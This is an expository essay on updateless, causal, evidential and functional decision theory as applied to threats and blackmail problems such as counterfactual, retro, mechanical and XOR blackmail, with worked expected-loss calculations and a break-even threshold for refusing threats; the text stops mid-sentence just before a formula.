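# Updateless decision-making and threats: when to ignore evidence that a threat is credible

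## What makes a threat credible, and what does it mean to decide without updating?

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. In most other theories, the agent revises its probabilities in light of the evidence and takes whichever action now looks best. The two approaches usually recommend the same action, but they can differ when other agents predict how someone will respond to evidence and act on that prediction. People who make threats have a strong reason to attempt such predictions. An updateless agent may therefore refuse a demand even when it has excellent evidence that refusing will bring about the threatened harm.

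Suppose a threatener demands something from a victim, who would lose 1 by handing it over. If the victim refuses, the threatener can inflict a punishment that makes the victim lose 10, but the threatener would also lose an amount *c* by punishing and gain nothing. A victim who refuses and isn't punished loses nothing. At first the victim has some reason to doubt that the threatener would punish a refusal. Then the victim gets proof that it will, and has to decide whether to give in to the demand.

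### Why a costly threat invites doubt

A threat here is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other meets a demand, where carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. This last condition excludes much of what people ordinarily call threats. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that someone who promises to fight if attacked may only be reporting what he would want to do anyway. The puzzling threats are those like a driver's threat to ram a car that will not give way, or a union's threat of a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener in these cases has no incentive to do the harm, even after the other party refuses.

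A threat is credible when the victim has good reason to think that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. The victim need not be certain. Suppose it loses 10 if punished and 1 if it yields. If it puts the chance of being punished for refusing at *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so yielding looks better whenever *p* is above one in ten.

The chance that a threat is carried out may be low because the threat can influence the victim only before then. Once the victim has refused, the threatener can either spend *c* and get nothing for it or walk away. Game theory formalizes this doubt, and Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of the interest in it to Schelling's work on commitment. A strategy is a plan of action for every contingency a player might observe. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which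 each does as well as it can given the others. The small case has two Nash equilibria, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In one, the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the victim yields. In the other, the threatener plans to let a refusal go and the victim refuses.

The first equilibrium rests on a plan that the threatener never has to carry out. Reinhard Selten's condition of subgame perfection rules it out by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. After a refusal, the threatener loses *c* by punishing and nothing by letting the matter go, so the plan to punish violates the condition. Only the second equilibrium remains, and the victim can ignore the threat.

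The threatener can reverse this result by binding itself. Suppose it signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party a forfeit *F*, larger than *c*, if it ever lets a refusal go unpunished. After a refusal, it now loses *c* if it punishes and *F* if it does not. Punishing is now the better move, so subgame perfection no longer rules it out, and the victim yields. The threatener gains by making one branch of the game worse for itself, because play never enters that branch. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two parties heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. Once one party has visibly lost that power, only the other can prevent the accident.

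### Evidence that the threatener means it

The victim may learn something about the threatener's character. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener may also pretend to want revenge so much that he would accept the damage to himself, although Schelling thought this option was mostly open to people who really are vengeful. Such evidence suggests that the threatener does not weigh *c* as a cool observer would.

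Evidence of a binding commitment makes a threat credible even to a victim who believes the threatener is completely calm. The evidence might be a contract with a third party, a reputation staked in public, or an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences. Contracts are weaker evidence than they seem because the victim can offer the third party a modest sum to release the threatener, as Schelling noted of a similar device in haggling over a house. A contract is convincing only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons to refuse.

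Finally, the victim may see the harm already under way, as when a strike enters its first week. The victim then has little left to infer about the threatener's willingness, but yielding can now prevent less of the harm. If the victim has already suffered 4 of the threatened 10 and yielding would stop the rest, yielding gives up 1 to save 6. If nothing can stop the rest, yielding saves nothing, and the victim should keep its 1 under any decision theory.

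Schelling also argued that the victim can commit itself in turn, make itself unreachable by messages, or appear too obstinate to heed a threat. Real obstinacy may work best because it is the most convincing. But he wrote that "the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the threat is made", meaning before the threatener has committed itself. By that standard, a victim that already has proof that the threat is credible is too late and should hand over the 1. Under an updateless theory, that conclusion may not follow.

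### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) contrasts updateless decision-making with the ordinary method of deciding under uncertainty. In the ordinary method, the agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before the evidence arrives. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This step is called conditioning, and the new probabilities are the posterior. The agent then calculates the expected utility of each action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their posterior probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

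For example, suppose the victim would lose 10 if punished and 1 if it yielded, and its prior gives a 5% chance that this threatener would punish a refusal. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the victim refuses. Then it sees what looks like a signed contract, which it thinks a real punisher would show it 90% of the time and a bluffer 1% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.045 and 0.0095, and rescaling gives a posterior of about 83% that the threatener will punish. Refusing now has an expected loss of 8.3, so the victim yields. If no bluffer could produce the document, the posterior would be 100% and the expected loss from refusing would be the full 10.

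A victim who reasons in this way is updateful, meaning that it chooses the action that is best by the probabilities it holds after taking in the evidence. An updateless victim compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. If the victim might receive either a bare threat or a threat with proof, it has four policies to compare: always yield, always refuse, yield only to a threat with proof, or yield only to a bare threat. It scores all four by its prior, picks the best, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. The comparison includes possible courses of events in which no threat ever arrives, which conditioning on the threat would exclude.

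Whether to update is a separate question from what counts as a consequence of a choice, which decision theorists also dispute. In causal decision theory, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it in a critical review of a rival theory, the agent considers what might happen if she chose each option and weighs the possible outcomes by their probability. The theory treats her choice as an intervention in the world, so nothing she does now changes a forecast already made.

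Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. A problem set from MIT defines the value of an option *A* as the sum, over its outcomes *O*, of *v*(*OA*) · *p*(*O* | *A*), where *v*(*OA*) is the value of getting *O* by way of *A*.

Functional decision theory, the rival Schwarz was reviewing, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place, such as the agent's head and someone else's accurate model of the agent. The agent picks the output that would have the best overall results if it were produced everywhere the procedure runs.

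The three theories give different answers to some blackmail problems in the literature. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), the standard forms of causal and evidential decision theory are both updateful.

### Wei Dai's proposal and its correction

The updateless theory began as a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, *S*. *S* has its own source code and an input *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output *Y*. Wei Dai described the world as a program that calls *S* at various points, or a list of candidate programs that do. For each possible *Y*, *S* estimates how those programs would run if it returned *Y* on input *X*, then returns the *Y* with the highest expected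 utility. He left much of this open, including how an agent should form beliefs about the logical consequences of its own output. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition" supplies these beliefs, without explaining how.

The agent never conditions on *X* in this procedure. Programs that neither call *S* with input *X* nor otherwise depend on what it would return drop out of the comparison, because the choice makes no difference to them. Programs in which another agent predicts what *S* would do on input *X* stay in, even if *S* never receives *X* there. That is why the algorithm pays in the counterfactual mugging, a problem in which an agent that would pay after losing a coin toss receives a reward only if it wins.

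The 2009 version still picked one output at a time, and Wei Dai published a correction in February 2010. The wiki entry illustrates the fault with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If it sees heads and believes it would have taken $10 on tails, its best choice is $10. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails and believes it would have taken $10 on heads. An agent with these beliefs gets $10 when it could have had $20.

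The cure is to select the whole input-output mapping at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both versions in exact notation, and in slightly simplified form the corrected one reads:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(outcome | *f*) × U(outcome), summed over all outcomes

*f*\* = the policy *f* with the highest EU(*f*)

action = *f*\*(observation)

The first two lines contain no observation, so the agent could in principle carry them out before it has seen anything. It uses the observation only in the third line, to look up the chosen policy's action for that observation. The correction matters for threats because the victim's answer to a bare threat and its answer to a threat with proof are two entries in a single mapping, and a threatener deciding whether supplying proof is worth the effort will care about both.

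When does this give different advice from the ordinary recipe? In many problems the agent's policy affects the outcome only through the action it actually takes, and the chance of each observation is the same whatever the policy. The sum then splits into separate parts, one for each observation:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(observation) × (expected utility of taking *f*(observation), given that observation)

The agent can maximise each part independently, and the best entry for each observation is the action an updateful agent would take after making that observation. The split fails if P(observation) depends on *f*. AlephNeil describes such cases as containing "telepathic robots", mechanical agents that react to the player's strategy whether or not the player has acted on it yet. They are more often called predictors, agents that foresee another agent's policy, perfectly or with some error, and act on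 the forecast. If the threatener is a predictor, the probability that the victim ever receives the threat may depend on how the victim would respond to it.

The result resembles commitment but requires more of the agent. According to the wiki entry, an updateless agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of each one beforehand. Schwarz, writing about a different problem, observes that an agent who binds its later self turns that self into something like an automaton, which executes a plan without deciding anything. Hardly anyone disputes that binding oneself in this way can be beneficial. The updateless claim is that a victim should refuse if that is the best policy, even when no contract or device prevents the victim from handing over the 1.

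### Updateless does not mean ignorant

An updateless agent takes in all the evidence that other agents do, although its name suggests otherwise. Wei Dai's post includes an example with no predictor. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and somebody draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and receives a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. An ordinary learner would give the same answer, and the agent has to watch every draw to follow this policy.

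The policy determines which actions the knowledge changes. An updateless victim who has seen the proof will say, if asked, that punishment is certain to follow a refusal. It can also make a side bet on that, as long as the bet doesn't affect whether anyone threatens it. If its policy is still to refuse, it refuses fully expecting to lose 10, when it could have lost only 1 by giving in.

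## How do the main decision theories answer blackmail that has already arrived?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, have devised several problems in which a blackmail message has already arrived and the victim knows the rule the sender used to decide whether to send it. The problems differ in what refusing achieves, and the decision theories disagree in different ways on each.

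### Counterfactual blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher obtains the agent's source code and can use it to predict without error how the agent would respond. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus activates after a day unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. The agent now receives a message proving that the virus has been released.

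The threat could hardly be more credible, because only the agent can still prevent the harm. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the release of the virus as given. It pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also pays, because it already knows from the message that the virus is out, so its action gives it no further evidence about that.

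Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with an agent that chooses between the policies of always paying and never paying. The researcher foresees which policy the agent chooses. If the agent always pays, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If it never pays, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore adopts the policy of never paying and follows it by refusing the demand it has already received.

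A programmer who follows causal decision theory, and who expects the agent to meet such a researcher, would build an agent that refuses. The dispute is only about what the agent should do once the message has arrived. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is never worse than updating, because a policy chooser can always choose to act as an updateful agent would, while an updateful agent cannot always imitate a policy chooser. That is true if we score both agents by the prior, because refusers don't receive the message. But among agents that have received it, those that pay lose less.

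It therefore depends on the researcher being a responsive threatener, one who threatens only after predicting that the victim will yield. A victim that suspected the researcher of releasing viruses whatever the prediction would have to weigh its options differently.

### Why a causal agent cannot fully repair itself

A causal agent might rewrite itself to refuse blackmail if it sees beforehand that it would do better that way. Soares and Fallenstein agree that it sometimes will. If the agent expects someone to read its code tomorrow, it can cause a different prediction by changing the code today, so causal reasoning favours the change.

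The retro blackmail problem is designed to defeat this remedy. The payoffs are the same, but the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can modify itself after the researcher takes the copy and before the researcher decides about the virus, and the researcher allows for this in the prediction.

The causal agent reasons that modifying itself now cannot change what the researcher concludes from the old code. If the researcher predicts a refusal, no virus comes and the modification is useless. If the researcher predicts payment, the virus comes, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The modification can only hurt, so the agent declines it. An agent certain that the virus was coming would spend $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the modification, because it would lose $50 million if the modification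 were installed. The researcher can also follow this reasoning, and so predicts payment and releases the virus. Offering the same modification earlier would not help, since the researcher would still consult the original code.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the problem to what they call an optimisation target, which combines an agent's preferences with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, a causal agent would modify itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. Afterwards it would decline the same modification, because it now regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same, but it treats fewer things as open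 to its influence. A causal agent that repairs itself is therefore protected only against predictions that start from its code after the repair.

Choosing a policy instead of a single act does not stop a causal agent from paying. An updateless causal agent still counts only what its policy physically causes, and its policy did not cause the old code. If it puts the chance of the virus at *q*, it expects to lose 100*q* million dollars by a policy of paying and 150*q* million by a policy of refusing, so it pays whenever *q* is above zero.

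To refuse here, the agent must also reason as functional decision theory does and treat the researcher's reconstruction from the old code as another run of its own algorithm. It can then conclude that if it accepts the modification, the instance in the researcher's analysis accepts it too, and no virus comes. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return. A causal decision theorist could also deny that anything needs repair, on the grounds that the agent made the best of a prediction it could not affect and was unlucky that the researcher got its old code.

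### Mechanical blackmail

Functional decision theory formalizes the idea of choosing an algorithm's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply it to a simpler case in *Functional Decision Theory*. A victim is reading a letter from a blackmailer who has information that incriminates them both. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay on receiving the letter.

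The difference between the causal and the functional answer lies in two expressions. With the references to the agent's own beliefs left out, they read:

Causal: choose the action *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

Functional: choose the action *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

E(*V*) is the expected value of the outcome, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The "do" operation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

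The causal agent sets ACT, its physical action, and holds the letter fixed as an observation. Setting ACT to "pay" loses $1,000 and setting it to "refuse" loses $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The evidential agent also pays, and the blackmailer knew that both would.

The functional agent sets a different variable, the output of its decision procedure when the input is a blackmail letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. If the output is "pay", she predicts payment and runs the program, the letter arrives, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she predicts refusal and never runs the program, so no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing. A separate variable, the procedure's output when there is no letter, then determines what the agent does. This is why the agent, even with the letter in hand, compares paying with a world in which no blackmail came.

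The formula selects one output at a time, as Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory did. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather select a whole policy, but that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Both versions give the same answer for a single letter.

A blackmailer who makes mistakes can change the answer. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. A refuser then faces blackmail 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. The functional agent still refuses, even in the rare case where the letter has come by mistake and refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, because the policy of refusing saves $100 on average. The agent would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%, the break-even point. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would pay at 0.011%, but refusing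 would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

If the predictor is perfect, no refuser ever holds the letter, which can make the problem seem contradictory. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares answers a correspondent who raised this objection to perfect predictors in general. He argues that a deterministic agent will take only one of its options, so whenever it deliberates it considers some events that cannot happen. The predictor has to imagine the agent with a letter to find out what it would do, and the agent's response determines whether that situation can occur. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a cleaner condition for a well-defined problem, which is that the prediction must depend on the agent's rule for responding to observations and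 not on the action it ends up taking. Mechanical blackmail meets this condition because the blackmailer predicts how the agent would respond to a letter, and that response is defined whether or not she sends one.

### Does the functional agent ignore information?

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that their agent ignores the letter it has received. They reply that the agent does respond to this evidence, by changing which variable it intervenes on. If it has received a letter, it sets the output for "blackmail". If it hasn't, it sets the output for "no blackmail", and the two outputs can differ.

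The reply shows that the agent doesn't behave identically whatever it sees. But complaints about ignored evidence are usually about probabilities, and the letter doesn't affect the probabilities in this comparison. If the blackmailer enclosed conclusive proof that the program is running, that could sway an updateful victim who had taken the letter for a bluff. For the functional agent, it would change only the label on the variable. As long as the blackmailer also predicts the response to a letter with proof, the agent still calculates that paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses nothing. Soares is more open about this in the MIRI dialogue, where he describes an agent in a related problem as "not updating on the fact that they're holding the letter".

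The charge is correct about how the agent weighs its options, but it misdescribes what the agent believes, since the agent knows the cost when it refuses. Critics of the theory dispute whether such a refusal can be rational. According to Schwarz, decision theorists commonly accept that being irrational would be better in some situations, and blackmail is his first example. Someone who holds that view can accept that the agent who refuses ends up better off and still call the refusal a mistake.

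Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept this division between winning and being rational. They claim that functional decision theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. How much this supports refusal depends on what counts as behaviour. *Updateless decision theories*, a short entry on the reference site Arbital, gives two standards. For an updateless theory, a fair payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any observation, while for an updateful theory it may depend only on what the agent does given the observation it actually receives. In mechanical blackmail, a refuser receives no letter because she would not have paid if she had received one. The problem is therefore fair only by the updateless standard, so an updateful theorist need not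 accept it as a test.

Whichever standard is chosen, the functional agent has the advantage of needing no commitment device, whereas causal and evidential agents would both pay for one beforehand. It also doesn't wish it could switch temporarily to causal reasoning when the blackmail letter arrives, because it expects that agents disposed to switch would attract more blackmail.

### XOR blackmail is a different kind of case

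Another problem from the same researchers is called blackmail but involves no threat in the sense used here. In the original version, Soares and Fallenstein's "evidential blackmail", an agent has invested in a company, and there are rumours about its chief executive. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

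Later papers use a smaller example, called XOR blackmail, in which a possible termite infestation would cost $1,000,000 and the letter asks for $1,000. The name comes from the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

The evidential agent pays. Once the message has come, paying would mean that there is no scandal and she loses $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and she loses $150 million. Defenders of evidential decision theory often argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations will not treat her action as further evidence about the world, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that here she pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

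The causal agent refuses. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain why for the termite version. For an agent holding the letter, the probability of an infestation is lower conditional on paying than conditional on refusing. But the probability is the same under do(pay) and do(refuse), because paying has no effect on termites. They call the correlation spurious. Paying therefore leaves the causal agent $1,000 poorer, whatever probability it gives to termites after reading the letter.

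The functional agent also refuses, although it imagines the alternatives differently. In the MIRI dialogue, Soares lists four conceivable worlds, with or without a letter and with or without termites. If the agent is a payer, the only possible worlds are a letter without termites and termites without a letter. If it is a refuser, the only possible worlds are a letter with termites and no letter with no termites. The agent's choice determines which pair is possible, but not how often termites occur. Paying $1,000 only makes the letter arrive in the world without termites instead of the world with them. With the original figures, a payer loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. A refuser loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases, an average of $0.6 million.

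Refusing is also the better policy in mechanical blackmail, but someone who refuses after the letter arrives loses $999,000 that paying would have saved, and only the effect of refusing on the blackmailer's prediction can justify that loss. Someone who refuses after receiving the termite letter loses nothing, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites. In the LessWrong wiki entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this case blackmail, because the sender did not put the termites there and the case is not what people normally understand by the word. He adds that for an agent known to refuse, the letter is a free and reliable warning. XOR blackmail therefore does not support refusing credible threats, since someone can refuse the termite letter for purely causal reasons and still pay the mechanical blackmailer.

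An evidential agent may also have a reason to refuse. Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that a predictor may work by simulating the agent. The agent then cannot know whether it is the real recipient or the simulation, which makes its reasoning "more updateless". A rough calculation with the original figures shows how this could lead it to refuse, assuming it gives even odds to each possibility and cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, its answer fixes the real agent's policy, with average losses of $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing. If it is the real recipient, the losses are $100 million for paying and $150 million for refusing. Averaging the two cases gives $100.1 million for paying and $75.3 million for refusing, so it refuses. This reasoning fails if the researcher predicts without a simulation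 that the agent could mistake for its own situation.

### Two axes of disagreement

MacDermott and colleagues offer a classification that helps sort these verdicts. They draw a decision problem as a causal graph and give each variable a "mechanism" that determines how it responds to its inputs. The mechanism for an action is the agent's decision rule, which in these problems is the same as its policy. In this framework, agents can differ in two ways.

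Decision theories differ in whether the agent connects its choice with the outcome evidentially, causally or functionally, and in whether the agent is updateful or updateless. The functional approach differs from the causal one in that its model also includes logical dependence, such as the dependence of two copies of a program on the same code. MacDermott and colleagues stress that an updateless agent must both compare decision rules and stop conditioning on its observation. An agent that compared whole rules while still conditioning on the blackmail letter would in most problems act like any other updateful agent.

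They apply the resulting six theories to Newcomb-type problems and the prisoner's dilemma but not to blackmail. Applied to the problems above, for a victim who has already received the message, the six theories give these answers:

| Theory | Counterfactual and mechanical blackmail | Retro blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | pay | pay | pay |
| Updateful causal | pay | pay | refuse |
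| Updateful functional | pay | pay | refuse (on one reading) |
| Updateless evidential | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Updateless causal | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Updateless functional | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| What refusing requires | being updateless | being updateless and not purely causal | being updateless or not evidential |

In counterfactual and mechanical blackmail, whether an agent pays depends only on whether it updates on the threat. Functional decision theory refuses in these cases because it is updateless. An updateless causal agent would refuse too, so functional decision theory's special notion of dependence makes no difference here. That notion matters in retro blackmail, where the prediction is based on code that the agent's present policy cannot physically affect.

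The entry for the updateful functional agent is qualified because the agent's choice depends on when it takes the letter into account. MacDermott and colleagues say that it "intuitively" disagrees with the updateful evidential agent over XOR blackmail, which would mean that it refuses. It refuses if it first uses the letter to set the probability of termites, then holds that probability fixed while it imagines changing its output. If it imagines the change first and then takes the letter into account, the letter again implies that a payer has no termites, and the agent pays.

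The updateless evidential agent gives the same answers as the functional agent in every column, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. It also avoids a serious difficulty with the functional agent, which needs to know what would follow if its own algorithm had a different output. They note that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how it could learn this from observation and experiment. The updateless evidential agent needs only the statistical association between policies and outcomes, such as how often known refusers receive blackmail letters.

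## What does the updateless calculation recommend when a threat looks more credible?

How often a victim known to refuse receives threats depends on who makes them. The researcher with the virus and the blackmailer with the program are both responsive threateners, so they threaten such a victim only by mistake. An unconditional threatener makes threats regardless of the victim's policy and punishes any refusal. If a victim might meet either kind, what the updateless calculation recommends depends on how common unconditional threateners are.

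Unconditional threateners can be rational. A gang might steal files from thousands of companies without studying any of them, then publish the files of every company that does not pay, even though each publication raises its risk of arrest. No single company's policy affects whether the gang threatens it.

### The break-even share

Suppose the victim will meet one potential threatener. The victim loses *D* if it yields to a threat and a larger amount, *H*, if it is punished. A share *q* of potential threateners is unconditional, while the rest are responsive and predict the victim's policy perfectly. The victim doesn't know which kind it will meet, so its prior probability of meeting an unconditional one is *q*.

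A victim whose policy is to yield receives a threat from either kind and loses *D* both ways. A victim whose policy is to refuse loses *H* to an unconditional threatener and nothing to a responsive one, who foresees the refusal and stays away. The average losses are:

Yielding: *q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × *D* = *D*

Refusing: *q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *qH*

Refusing is the better policy when *qH* is less than *D*, which means when *q* is below *D*/*H*.

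An updateless victim who loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished refuses if fewer than one in ten potential threateners are unconditional. If 5% are unconditional, refusing loses 0.5 on average and yielding loses 1. If 20% are unconditional, refusing loses 2 on average and yielding still loses 1, so the victim yields. The responsive threateners, whom a policy of refusing would have deterred, then also get what they demand.

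This model is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the share *q* is fixed, so nobody becomes an unconditional threatener because victims have started refusing. It also assumes that only the threatener makes predictions, and that all threats look the same to the victim, so the victim cannot yield to some and refuse others. The last assumption is that every threatener commits, when it makes its threat, to punishing a refusal, even one it did not expect.

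*q* is the share of unconditional threateners among everyone who would threaten the victim under at least one of its two policies, including responsive threateners who stay silent, so it can differ from their share of actual threats. Known refusers receive threats only from unconditional threateners, and someone who studied only those threats might wrongly conclude that *q* is 1. People who would never threaten the victim don't affect the threshold. If only one victim in fifty ever meets a potential threatener, both average losses are fifty times smaller and the comparison comes out the same.

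The threatener's own cost does not affect the threshold either. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion works, describes two people with $10,000 each. One can press a button that would destroy all of the other's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The threshold is again one in ten, and it would be the same if pressing the button cost her $5,000. A higher cost helps a refuser only by reducing the number of people who would press the button regardless.

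The essay also gives the victim a button, which would destroy $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to retaliate, pressing her button effectively costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. His threshold for refusing then falls from 10% to about 9.1%, because he loses more if she presses it. A policy of refusing and retaliating therefore beats one of simply refusing only if her higher cost reduces the share of unconditional threateners by more than about 9%.

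*D* may also be larger than the sum demanded because, as the essay points out, giving in can encourage others to make threats. If yielding to a demand for 1 leads to further demands that cost another 1, *D* is 2 and the threshold doubles to 20%.

### The same threshold in a game of Chicken

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) arrives at the same threshold in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In the paper's version, one driver, a predictor, moves first, and the other, Alice, sees that move before making her own. Alice loses 10 if both dare, 1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares after the predictor swerves.

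A "normal" predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and makes the best reply to it. If she would swerve on seeing it dare, it dares. If she would dare anyway, it swerves. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. Alice knows from the start that both types exist, but not which one she faces. (It would be a different problem if the crazy type had never occurred to her.) She compares two policies. One is always to dare, and the other is to dare if the predictor swerves and swerve if it dares. With *p*(*C*) as her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, her expected utilities are:

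Always dare: −10 × *p*(*C*)

Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

In Chicken, swerving is better when *p*(*C*) is above 1/10. Daring corresponds to refusing, swerving to yielding, and the crazy predictor to the unconditional threatener. A predictor that has dared has no further move, so the question of whether it would carry out its threat does not arise. It does not arise in the threat model either, because that model assumes threateners bind themselves.

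In a LessWrong comment thread, *open minded updatelessness*, the commenter Dagon objected that allowing for an irrational opponent is a "HUGE change in the setup". A defender of the model replied that crazy types need not be irrational, since they might have preferences that always make daring the best move. Dagon also remarked that "crazy" could just as well mean a normal opponent who committed first. If so, *q* should include every ordinary threatener who committed before considering what the victim would do, and it could be much larger than the share of fanatics.

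The defender asked another critic in the thread whether agents should never swerve, however high their prior probability of meeting a crazy type. Under the formula, an updateless Alice swerves if that prior probability is above one in ten.

### What a refuser learns from receiving a threat

Suppose *q* is 5%, the victim's policy is to refuse, and a threat arrives. A responsive threatener would not have sent it. For this victim, the probability that the threatener is unconditional is therefore:

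(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0) = 1

The victim can be sure from the threat alone, without a contract or other sign of commitment, that the threatener will punish a refusal. Its policy still requires it to refuse, so it loses 10 when it could have lost 1. This is an uncomfortable consequence of successful deterrence, because the more effectively a policy of refusing deters responsive threateners, the more certain a refuser can be that any threat it does receive is real.

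After receiving a threat, an updateful victim asks how likely this particular threatener is to punish a refusal. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* describes an early analysis of that question by Ellsberg, an economist. One of his examples was a New York bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman gave a teller a note saying that the clear liquid in her glass was acid. She threatened to throw it at him, and he handed over $3,420.

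Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of punishment above which such a victim should comply. Casselman calculates it for a victim who loses 20 by complying, 100 if punished, and nothing if he resists and the threatener backs down. The critical risk is 1/5, which is again *D*/*H*, the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. Updateful and updateless victims therefore use the same threshold but compare different probabilities with it. If complying loses 1 and punishment loses 10, the threshold is 10%. The updateful victim puts the chance of punishment at 100% and yields, while the updateless victim uses its prior of 5% and refuses.

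*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists ways to make a threat more convincing, such as putting up a forfeit or appearing irrational. These can push an updateful victim's estimate above the critical risk, but they don't change the prior that an updateless victim used to choose its policy. If that policy treats all threats alike, a more convincing threat won't change the victim's response.

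If 100 updateful victims each meet one potential threatener, all 100 receive a threat and yield, losing 1 each, or 100 in total. Among 100 refusers, 95 never receive a threat and five lose 10 each, for a total of 50. Those five would have saved 9 each by yielding, or 45 altogether, but a policy of yielding would also have drawn threats from the other 95 threateners, adding losses of 95.

An updateful victim can accept all of this arithmetic and still yield. It may agree that it would have been better to be a refuser, but the threat has arrived, and the 95 cases without a threat can no longer help it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that comparing policies would not change its answer if it conditioned on the threat first.

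Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that it "may seem strange" for an agent not to condition on its own observation. They suggest that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or existed only in the blackmailer's prediction. In the example with 100 victims, each of the 95 responsive threateners imagines making a threat and foresees a refusal, while the five unconditional ones make real threats. If the victim must respond the same way to all 100, refusing saves 1 in each imagined case and loses an extra 9 in each real one. But this is only an analogy. A victim who faces a threat and knows that it is not being imagined also knows that its threatener is one of the five unconditional ones.

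### When the threatener makes mistakes

Perfect prediction is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a responsive threatener predicts correctly with probability *r*, whichever policy the victim has. It then threatens a refuser by mistake with probability 1 − *r*, and threatens a yielder only with probability *r*. If threateners carry out mistaken threats too, the average losses become:

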